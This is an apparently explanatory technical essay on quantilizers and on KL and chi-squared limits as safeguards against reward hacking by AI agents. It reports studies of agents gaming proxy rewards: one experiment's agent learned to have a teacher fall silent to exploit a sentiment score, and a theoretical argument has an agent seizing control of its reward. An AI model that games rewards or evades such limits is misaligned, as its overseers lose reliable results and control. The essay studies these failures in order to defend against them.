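Suppose the designers know that c has a standard deviation of at most σ under γ, as well as an average of at most k. They can then limit the agent's chi-squared divergence from γ, which averages the squared departure of the probability ratio from 1:

χ²(π‖γ) = Σ γ(a) · (π(a)/γ(a) − 1)².

To see why this is enough, compare the agent's expected cost with the reference policy's:

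E_π[c] − E_γ[c] = Σ γ(a) · (π(a)/γ(a) − 1) · (c(a) − E_γ[c]).

Subtracting E_γ[c] in the last bracket changes nothing, because the middle bracket averages to zero under γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of one factor's average square times the square root of the other's. Here those square roots are √χ² and at most σ, so

E_π[c] ≤ k + σ · √χ²(π‖γ).

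The proof never uses the sign of c, so this guarantee holds even when benefits and losses are unbounded. Designers who know only a bound on the second moment, E_γ[c²] ≤ s², get a similar bound of s · √(1 + χ²).

A limit on χ² is weaker than a limit on R, since χ² is never more than R − 1 but can be far less. Suppose the reference policy γ takes an action once in a million times and the agent takes it once in a thousand. Then R is at least 1,000, but if the agent otherwise behaves like γ, χ² is only about 1 and the agent's expected cost is at most about k + σ. If the cost of such a rare action were much above 1,000σ, the standard deviation would exceed its limit.

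The new bound is sometimes looser than k/q. In the paint plant example, a cost of 10 with probability 0.001 gives k = 0.01 and σ ≈ 0.32. For a 0.1-quantilizer over many small actions, χ² is 9 and the new bound is about 0.96, while k/q is 0.1. Designers who know σ and know that costs are non-negative should calculate both bounds. They may find σ harder to estimate than k, because squaring the costs gives even more weight to rare disasters.

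Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the standard deviation with a correlation. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's averages, and call them Ũ and Ṽ. Under γ, the difference Ũ − rṼ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so the same inequality gives

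E_π[Ṽ] ≥ (1/r) · (E_π[Ũ] − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Suppose r = 0.8 and the scores follow a normal distribution. An agent that samples from the top half of the ranking gains 0.80 standard deviations of proxy reward and has χ² = 1. The penalty is 0.60, so its guaranteed gain in true reward is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations. An agent that samples from the top tenth gains 1.755 in proxy reward, but its χ² of 9 raises the penalty to 1.8, so it has no guaranteed improvement.

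Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. It is

E_π[Ṽ] ≥ r · E_π[Ũ] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[Ũ]²).

The subtraction under the last root removes the part of the agent's departure from γ that follows the proxy, since the correlation already determines how the true reward behaves there. The guarantee for the top half rises from 0.25 to 0.28. However, both formulas are positive under the same condition, E_π[Ũ] > √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the sharper analysis guarantees a larger improvement but doesn't show that any additional policies beat the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every r below 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but their bound never rises above zero.

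For an agent that makes many decisions, these formulas have to compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, because small changes to individual decisions can add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin, and an agent that gives slightly less each time can bring the patient to dangerous glucose levels. Without any penalty, the agent's true reward was −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty on individual action probabilities raised it to −74,800, and one on occupancy measures raised it to −47,600. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers couldn't identify without seeing the true reward.

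### Knowing that large costs are exponentially rare

With a still stronger assumption about c, the designers need only limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(π‖γ) = E_π[log(π(a)/γ(a))].

The assumption is that c has a bounded exponential moment, meaning that E_γ[e^(tc)] ≤ M for some t > 0. The probability of a cost above x under γ is then at most M · e^(−tx). For example, if t = 1 and M = 2, the reference policy incurs a cost above 20 with probability at most about four in a billion.

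To derive the bound, rewrite the average over γ as an average over π, and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log M ≥ log E_π[e^(tc) · γ(a)/π(a)] ≥ t · E_π[c] − D_KL(π‖γ).

Rearranging gives E_π[c] ≤ (D_KL(π‖γ) + log M)/t.

For a q-quantilizer, the KL divergence is at most log(1/q). Making q ten times smaller therefore adds at most 2.3/t to this limit on the expected cost, but multiplies k/q by ten. The table compares what designers can conclude about a 0.01-quantilizer that never takes some of the reference policy's actions.

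| What the designers know about c under γ | What they must limit | Largest expected cost at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most k, no benefits | Largest ratio | 100k |
| Mean at most k, benefits at most b | Largest ratio | 100k + 99b |
| Mean at most k, losses at most L | Distance of the smallest ratio below 1 | L |
| Mean at most k only | Any departure from γ | No limit |
| Mean at most k, standard deviation at most σ | χ² divergence | k + 9.95σ |
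| E_γ[e^(tc)] at most M | KL divergence | (4.6 + log M)/t |

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit does not work if large errors are more common than this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score well on a learned model of human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, partly to limit the damage from errors in the ratings model. In the paper, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, so X corresponds to the hidden cost c.

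An error X has a heavy tail if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily large average error and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction raises the probability of a very rare, very large error. Suppose X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and so exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 0.001 increases the average error by about 1,000 or more, but its KL divergence is only about 0.034. If the tail were e^(−x) instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 1,000.

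Such a policy can have an enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than the original model. The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. The researchers then searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy using the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible responses. These tests also only provide evidence about errors in the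 scores, and designers worried about rare disasters would need evidence about the disasters themselves.

Light tails alone don't make high scores trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that V has no upper limit and that V and X are light-tailed and independent of each other. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and they give an example where it fails. V follows a standard normal distribution and is measured perfectly when it is below −1 or above 1, but with added normal noise of standard deviation 2 when it is in between. The errors average zero at every value of V, yet almost all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors.

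### Best-of-n sampling compared with quantilizing

Best-of-n sampling generalizes the earlier ten-draw rule. The agent takes the best of n draws from γ, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as it is under γ. Developers often use this method with language models because it needs no further training. With evenly spread scores, best-of-10 averaged 0.91, compared with 0.95 for a quantilizer with the same limit on the probability ratio.

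This comparison is fair only if R is the right quantity to limit. The table below also includes two other rules. One makes the probability ratio rise linearly with the score above some threshold, which gives the highest score for a given χ² divergence. The other makes the ratio proportional to e^(U/β), where β is a positive number that sets how mild the agent is, which gives the highest score for a given KL divergence. In this example, best-of-10 has a χ² divergence of 4.26 and a KL divergence of 1.40. In each column, the other rules are adjusted to match best-of-10 on one measure.

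| Rule | Average score at R = 10 | Average score at χ² = 4.26 | Average score at KL = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.877 |
| Straight-line rule | 0.933 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Exponential rule | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The quantilizer is best if the designers know only the average cost, and worst if they know that large costs are exponentially rare. Best-of-10 is never the best of the four, but at equal KL divergence it is almost as good as the exponential rule.

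In their analysis of best-of-n, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that the second moment of the proxy's error (its mean squared error) under the original model is ε². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy can overstate the average reward of best-of-n by at most ε√n. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss grows at about this rate, so drawing more samples eventually makes the answers worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased.

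Drawing few samples limits this loss but makes the agent more likely to miss good answers. Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall against a better policy whose χ² divergence from the original model is not too large. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is of order ε^(2/3). Their alternative samples approximately from the straight-line rule and has a shortfall of order ε, which they prove is the best that any method can guarantee. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n nearly matches the alternative if the better policy also makes no answer much more likely than the original model does.

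### Choosing one action or sampling

Many learning systems balance proxy utility against resemblance to the reference policy. A simple way to do this is to choose the single action with the highest value of U(a) + β log γ(a), so that rarer actions need higher proxy utility to be chosen. However, always taking one action still gives a large probability ratio unless that action is common under γ. With 1,000 equally likely actions, log γ(a) is the same for all of them, so the penalty has no effect and the agent maximizes proxy utility.

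An agent can instead choose the whole distribution π that maximizes E_π[U] − β · D_KL(π‖γ). Expanding the divergence shows how this differs:

E_π[U] − β · D_KL(π‖γ) = E_π[U + β log γ] + β · H(π).

Here H(π) = −E_π[log π] is the entropy, which is larger the more evenly π spreads its choices. The simple rule leaves this term out, so nothing rewards the agent for spreading its choices. When the term is included, the exponential rule gives the best distribution, in which π(a) is proportional to γ(a) · e^(U(a)/β).

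If U lies between 0 and 1, no probability ratio under this rule can exceed e^(1/β), so the expected hidden cost is at most k · e^(1/β) when costs are non-negative. With β = 0.5, that is about 7.4k. In the earlier example with one harmful action among 1,000, an agent using the exponential rule takes that action with a probability of at most 0.0074, so its expected cost is at most 0.074. The agent that picks one action by weighted sum takes the harmful action every time. The bound grows quickly as β shrinks, reaching about 22,000k at β = 0.1, although the actual largest ratio there may be much smaller. It would be about 10 if the scores were evenly spread.

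This is consistent with the result about heavy tails. Some policies with a small KL divergence are very harmful even when U is bounded, but the exponential rule does not produce them. If U has a heavy upper tail, the average of e^(U/β) under γ is infinite and the rule is undefined. Designers could cap the proxy to avoid this, but the cap may introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

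### Discarding the very top of the ranking

A quantilizer always keeps the highest-scoring actions. This makes sense when the designers know only the average cost. The adversary can place the harm anywhere in the ranking, so discarding the top actions would lower the score without reducing the worst-case cost. But if the designers expect errors to grow faster than scores, the highest-scoring actions may be worth less than those just below them.

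Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution under γ and the proxy measures it correctly, except that one in a thousand options, chosen at random, gets 5 extra points by mistake. Almost every option that scores 2 has a true utility of 2. But nearly every option that scores 5 has a true utility of 0 and got the extra points, because a true utility of 5 is far rarer than the mistake.

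| Score | Average true utility at that score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.94 |
| 3.25 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.02 |

A 0.01-quantilizer has an average true utility of 2.43 here, but a 0.001-quantilizer has only 0.57. If the 0.01-quantilizer also discards every option scoring above 3.5, its average rises to 2.64. An agent that fully trusted this model of the errors would not need to randomize and would pick an option scoring about 3.25.

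Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for independent heavy-tailed errors. They consider sampling from γ among options that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does when there are no ties. If the true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, the average true utility of these options approaches the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. A moderate threshold can therefore be better than a very high one.

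Discarding the top-scoring options is only as reliable as the error model behind it. In the example, suppose the designers think that one option in a thousand has the extra points, and they pick an option with a score of 3.25, expecting a true utility of 3.05. If the correct figure is one in a hundred, the average true utility of that option is only 1.75. If it is one in ten, the average is −0.88, which is worse than picking at random from the reference policy.

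## Where can a safe reference policy come from?

Every bound so far takes the reference policy γ as given and limits the harm an agent can do by departing from it. *Embedded Agency* points out that someone still has to find this trusted distribution and estimate its average error. Taylor and colleagues considered this the main problem with quantilizers. They found it hard to define a distribution in which a random draw from the top 1% will probably solve the task, while a random draw from the whole distribution is still safe.

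### Safe to sample from, but varied enough

Let s be the probability that an action drawn from γ solves the task, and let ε be the probability that it causes a catastrophe. A q-quantilizer multiplies each of these by at most 1/q. If the designers want it to succeed with probability p, and want a guarantee that it causes a catastrophe with probability at most δ, they need q ≤ s/p and ε ≤ qδ. Together these give

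ε ≤ sδ/p.

The harder the task is for the reference policy, the safer that policy has to be. Suppose a human engineer produces a working design once in a thousand attempts, and the agent's designers want a 0.95 chance of success with at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Then q can be at most about 0.001, and the engineer's own chance of causing a catastrophe can be at most about one in a billion.

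Either condition is easy to meet alone. A policy of always doing nothing may be perfectly safe, but its best part is no better than the rest. A uniform distribution over all sequences of keystrokes includes every program anyone could write, but s is tiny and nobody has a reason to think ε is much smaller. Most proposals start from what people do, in the hope of finding a policy between these extremes.

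### Recorded human actions

The most direct approach is to record what people did on similar jobs and let the agent choose among the best-scoring records. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect these recorded actions to do little harm that the reward misses. A teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

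Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that people cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion actions, designers would need about three billion independent records with no catastrophe. The agent also can't do better than the best action on record, and an action that was harmless where someone took it may be dangerous elsewhere. For example, spraying paint in a workshop with the doors open is much safer than spraying it in a sealed garage.

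Even a complete record of ordinary conduct might be a poor γ. MIRI reports Jessica Taylor's warning that quantilizers behave badly when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A painter who leaves for work a minute earlier or later could, through a long chain of events, cause or prevent a fatal road accident. The painter can't foresee either outcome, so the good and bad effects roughly cancel over the years.

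As in the earlier case of unlimited benefits and losses, the benefits and harms may no longer cancel out once the agent selects actions using the proxy. If the harmful departure times happen to score higher on the proxy, the agent causes the harms without the offsetting benefits. Designers therefore need ordinary actions to be fairly harmless individually, not just on balance.

### A learned model of a human

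Records of human actions don't cover new situations, so designers would probably train a model to predict what a person would do and then sample from it. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues listed robust imitation of humans as a separate open problem. One method trains the imitator to produce answers that a second system can't distinguish from a human's. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator only learns to write grammatically. Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether imitation could scale to a task like designing a new type of jet engine. Imitating the engineer might require a detailed psychological model, which could be harder to build than a system that does the engineering directly.

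Language models now imitate human writing on a huge range of subjects, so some of these doubts are weaker than they were. But people are often predictable, so a very accurate imitator can leave a quantilizer little choice. Suppose a model predicts the painter so accurately that on a particular morning it gives the brush a probability of 0.999. All the other actions share the remaining 0.001, and a 0.1-quantilizer can multiply that by at most ten, so it uses the brush at least 99% of the time, however badly the brush scores. To stop using the brush altogether, it would need q ≤ 0.001, which raises the harm bound to at least 1,000k. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but some of that variety would come from quirks of the learning algorithm rather than anything the painter might do.

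One possible answer is to vary the circumstances. People fail to act on many plans because the plans never occurred to them, rather than because they considered and rejected them. Designers could ask the model what the person would do if the options were listed in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if a random word had just come to mind, and use the resulting spread of actions as γ. This seems reasonable for most decisions but can make some worse. For example, changing the imagined temperature is a bad idea if the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. The person could also act unpredictably on purpose, but would then need a supply of random plans that are all safe, which is what the designers were looking for.

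### Small errors in the model

Let γ̂ be the learned version of γ, and suppose that it never overstates an action's true reference probability by more than a factor r, so that γ̂(a) ≤ r · γ(a) for every action. A quantilizer that samples from γ̂ satisfies

π(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q ≤ (r/q) · γ(a).

Its largest probability ratio relative to the true γ is therefore at most r/q, and the earlier argument gives

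E_π[c] ≤ rk/q.

Only overstatement weakens the bound. If the model understates an action's probability, the agent is just less likely to take it.

Suppose the painter would empty a drum of solvent into a reservoir with probability 10⁻¹², but the model assigns this a probability of 10⁻⁶. Then r is a million. If the action scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it with probability 10⁻⁴, and the bound is 100 million times k, not the 100 times k the designers expected. With k = 0.01, the action could have a hidden cost of 10¹⁰ without violating the assumption about the painter, and the agent's expected cost would be a million.

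Ordinary training gives almost no protection against this. Predictive models usually learn by raising the average log probability of the recorded actions, which penalizes them for understating what people often do. Moving a millionth of the total probability onto the reservoir lowers that average by only about a millionth, and no realistic test on fresh human data would detect the difference. If the painter would never do it, r is infinite and there is no bound. Errors also multiply when an action has many steps. A model that overstates each of 1,000 words in a written plan by 2% overstates the whole plan by a factor of about 400 million.

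Designers could instead call γ̂ itself the reference policy. The original bound then holds with the average hidden cost of γ̂ in place of k, but that cost may be as high as rk, and the painter's good record is no longer evidence that it is lower. Designers would have to examine the model's own behavior. If they can recognize harmful samples, this is at least easier than watching painters, because they can draw millions of samples from the model.

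### Pretrained language models

Developers already use a learned reference policy when they train language models with a KL penalty. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this policy is typically a frozen copy of the language model, which developers save after fine-tuning it on examples and before any reinforcement learning. The copy is used to stabilize training, which requires much less of it than a small k does.

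Pretrained models are arguably fairly safe to sample from. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* contrasts mimicking humans with open-ended reinforcement learning, which pushes models to solve problems by any route and is more likely to give them unintended capabilities. However, a pretrained model mimics everyone who wrote its training text, including people no designer would trust.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports safety scores, where higher is better, for a base version of the Llama language model. The model scored 88.1 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, 68.0 on passages from a large collection of training text, and 39.5 on a set of unsafe requests. More ordinary training left the last two scores at 67.4 and 35.0, while the paper's own training method raised them to 93.4 and 49.0. The paper also warns that simply filtering unsafe text out of the training data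 can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe inputs, so safety and variety can conflict in the choice of training data too. The safety tests look for common faults, so a model could score 100 on all of them and still have a one-in-a-million harmful behavior that a quantilizer would make a hundred times more likely.

### Staying close to an imitator

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL limit relative to a learned imitator can fail even if the trusted humans it imitates would never misbehave. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor. It considers every computable hypothesis about how these humans act, gives a hypothesis with a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), updates the weights on the recorded actions, and predicts with the weighted average. An agent then maximizes U subject to a fixed limit on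 its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime. Cohen and colleagues assume that a near-maximal U is itself a bad sign, for example because the agent can only get it by seizing control of its reward.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a hypothesis that fits the human record, and a simple event E that has never happened.
2. Construct a rival hypothesis that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts near-optimal pursuit of U.
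3. The rival needs only Δ extra bits, mainly to describe U, E and a target level of utility, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of data from before E can separate them.
5. Once E happens, the imitator must give near-optimal pursuit of U a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more, and the agent can switch to it at a total KL cost of about Δ bits.

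The agent incurs the penalty for switching only once, so the penalty does not grow with the length of the agent's life. More human data does not help much either. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still keep encountering new road conditions.

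The result is less damaging to a quantilizer than to an agent with a generous KL budget. If Δ is 100, the theorem guarantees only that the imitator pursues U near-optimally with probability at least about 10⁻³⁰, though the true probability might be much higher. A budget of 100 bits lets the agent adopt that behavior with certainty, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer over whole policies can multiply its probability by at most 100. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately can gain a factor of 100 each time, so 16 decisions could offset even a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

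Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, or word fragments. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

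The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student would then often say nothing either, and since an empty reply counts as neutral, each one scored 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added little more. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose Mixtral's own teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

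A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt a behavior that the reference policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving further than that from the people Mixtral learned from. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a low divergence per token is not reassuring.

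The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The figure for real conversations is also a guess. Silence is a simple behavior, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning a high reward, so the experiment does not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. It does show that an agent can push an imitator into a self-continuing pattern with only a small KL divergence. One reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, such as to a summary of the conversation as well as its tokens, because a summary of mutual silence would look odd. That seems worth trying, though the model of normal summaries would need to be accurate too.

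### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the average over hypotheses with a minimum. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of hypotheses with enough weight after updating, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two hypotheses about the painter remain:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
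|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spray gun | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Paint plant | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask a human | – | – | 0.10 |

If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overstates an action's probability. So r is at most 1, and a quantilizer that samples from the imitator regains the original bound of k/q, as long as asking for help is harmless. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the human. The leftover probability has to stay with the request for help. If the designers instead scaled the 0.90 up to 1, they would overstate the probabilities of some actions by as much as 11%, and by far more when the hypotheses disagree sharply.

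The correct hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the designers set the cutoff for inclusion below δ times that hypothesis's prior weight. An accurate description of a human is presumably very long, so its prior weight is tiny and the cutoff must be extremely low. The set could then be very large, and some hypothesis in it may rule out almost anything the agent would otherwise do.

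Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with realistic computing power. Taylor and colleagues described a similar approach, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, but efficient versions existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis. An obvious first attempt is to train several models and take the minimum over them, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent cautious about novel schemes by having it take seriously the possibility of a very large negative reward.

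### Weighting actions by a safety score

Designers could avoid modeling humans by building γ from a penalty I(a), such as a measure of how much action a changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They might make γ(a) proportional to e^(−λI(a)), where λ sets the penalty's strength.

The number of dangerous actions then matters as well as the penalty on each. Suppose there are a million harmless actions with a penalty of 0 and a trillion dangerous ones with a penalty of 10. With λ = 1, about 98% of the probability falls on the dangerous actions. With λ = 3, their share drops to about one in ten million, but a useful action with a penalty of 5 is three million times less likely than doing nothing. Raising λ makes the policy safer but reduces the variety of actions it is likely to take, and whether any λ leaves enough of both safety and variety depends on the task.

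The penalty also has to cover harmful actions, and if the designers could specify everything harmful, they would hardly need a quantilizer. The penalty doesn't have to be perfect, though, because a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to cause a harm that the penalty doesn't cover.

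## How useful can an agent be under such a bound?

A quantilizer's limit on expected hidden cost, k/q, grows as q shrinks, so designers need to know what extra usefulness they get in return. That depends on how they measure it:

- Expected proxy utility, E_π[U], is the agent's average score.
- Guaranteed true utility, derived earlier as E_π[U] − kR, is at least E_π[U] − k/q for a quantilizer.
- The chance of completing the task is the total probability that π gives to actions that complete it.

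These measures can rank agents differently. A maximizer has the highest expected proxy utility, but in the painter example its guaranteed true utility was about −9. An agent that always paints half a car may have the same average score as one that paints a whole car half the time, but only the second ever finishes painting a car.

### Tasks that either succeed or fail

Suppose each action either completes the task and scores 1 or fails and scores 0. Let p now be the probability that the reference policy completes the task (written s in the discussion of safe reference policies). A quantilizer fills its top fraction q with successful actions first. If q is at least p, they all fit, and each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. If q is smaller than p, the top fraction contains only successful actions. The agent therefore succeeds with probability min(1, p/q).

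Its harm limit is k/q, by the earlier proof. Dividing this by the chance of success gives the harm limit per success, which for any q from 1 down to p is

(k/q) / (p/q) = k/p.

The table shows this for p = 0.01 and k = 0.0001.

| q | Chance of success | Harm limit | Harm limit per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

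In the last row, q is below p, so the agent already succeeds every time. All the successful actions have the same score, and a quantilizer that orders them arbitrarily may concentrate on a few of them, which raises the harm limit for no benefit. If it instead divides the probability among them in proportion to γ, the harm limit stays at k/p however small q is.

No other decision rule has a lower harm limit per success. An agent whose largest ratio is R can succeed with probability at most Rp, because it makes no successful action more than R times as likely as γ does. If it succeeds with probability x, then R is at least x/p, so its worst-case harm, kR, is at least kx/p, or k/p per success.

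Someone who repeats the reference policy until it succeeds faces the same limit. They need 1/p attempts on average, so their total expected hidden cost is at most k/p. Selection replaces those attempts with one, which is valuable when there is only one chance or each attempt takes a year, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case harm.

Quantilizing may still reduce the actual harm. The agent's expected cost reaches k/p only if all of the reference policy's hidden cost comes from successful actions. If harm is unrelated to success, a quantilizer with q = p has an expected cost of at most k, whereas repeated attempts can have a total expected cost of k/p because the failures also do harm. Designers can't assume that harm is unrelated to success, since an extreme action like commissioning a paint plant may succeed for the same reasons that it does harm.

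Now suppose that the reference policy succeeds once in a million attempts, so p = 10⁻⁶. Near-certain success requires q of about 10⁻⁶, which makes the harm limit a million times k. To keep that limit at or below 0.01, k can be at most 10⁻⁸. If a 50% chance of success is acceptable, k can still be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

For such tasks, the guaranteed true utility is (p − k)/q when q is at least p. If p is greater than k, the best choice is q = p, which guarantees 1 − k/p. If p is less than k, every quantilizer has a negative guarantee, so the agent should do nothing.

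### Finding and recognizing a rare success

The agent also has to find a successful action. Suppose it draws n actions from γ, tests each one in a perfect simulation and carries out one that passes. It finds a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10⁻⁶, that is 63% after a million draws and 99% after about 4.6 million. This method is best-of-n sampling. On a pass-or-fail task, it has the same harm limit per success as a quantilizer because it raises the probability of every successful action by the same factor.

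A cleverer search of the same kind would not help much in general. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a limit for methods that can only draw from the reference policy and score what they draw. In some problems, coming close to a policy that makes some outputs up to M times as likely as the reference policy does takes about M draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the score is perfect. If M is a million, the search can therefore require about a million evaluations.

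The test must also be very accurate. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes best-of-n with a test that wrongly passes a fraction α of failures and wrongly rejects a fraction β of successes. However many draws the agent takes, its chance of true success approaches

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α),

which is the share of passing actions that really work. If the test passes 10% of failures and rejects no successes, this limit is 91% when p = 0.5 and only 9% when p = 0.01. For the one-in-a-million task, a test that wrongly passes one failure in a thousand limits true success to about 0.1%. Raising that to 99% would require a test that wrongly passes only about one failure in 100 million. "Near-certain success" in the earlier calculation is near-certain success according to the proxy, and on very hard tasks the proxy's false positives can easily outnumber the real successes.

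### Choosing q when success comes in degrees

When actions have many possible scores, designers can choose the q that maximizes E_π[U] − k/q. Suppose that U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Its derivative with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero when q = √(2k). The guaranteed value there is 1 − √(2k). Since q can't exceed 1, the best choice when k is 0.5 or more is q = 1, which is imitation.

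| k | Best q | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed value of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49995 |

At k = 0.005, quantilizing nearly doubles the guarantee. At k = 0.5, imitation is the best quantilizer but guarantees no more than doing nothing, and for larger k its guarantee is negative.

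Designers will probably estimate k badly, and underestimating it lowers the guarantee more than overestimating it does. Suppose they choose q = 0.1 because they believe k is 0.005. If k is really 0.05, their agent guarantees 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is no better than imitation, while the best q would have guaranteed about 0.68. If k is really 0.0005, their agent guarantees 0.945, while the best q would have guaranteed about 0.97. Underestimating k by a factor of ten therefore lowers the guarantee by 0.23, compared with 0.02 for overestimating it by the same factor, so designers who are unsure should assume a larger k.

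For scores with any continuous distribution, let t be the score at the threshold. Making the top fraction slightly larger changes its average score at a rate of (t − E_π[U])/q and changes the harm limit at a rate of −k/q². These effects balance when

E_π[U] − k/q = t,

so the best quantilizer's guaranteed value is the score of the worst action it might take. In the evenly spread case with k = 0.005, that score is 0.90.

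When scores are normally distributed, extra selection brings diminishing gains. The average score of the selected actions is 1.76 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.1, 2.67 at q = 0.01 and 3.37 at q = 0.001. These values of q are the best choices when k is about 0.047, 0.0034 and 0.00028 respectively. Each tenfold increase in selection here adds less than one standard deviation, and is worthwhile only if the reference policy is more than ten times safer.

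### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

Bits are another measure of how hard an agent selects. According to one argument, a q-quantilizer does about as well as a maximizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at q = 10⁻⁶.

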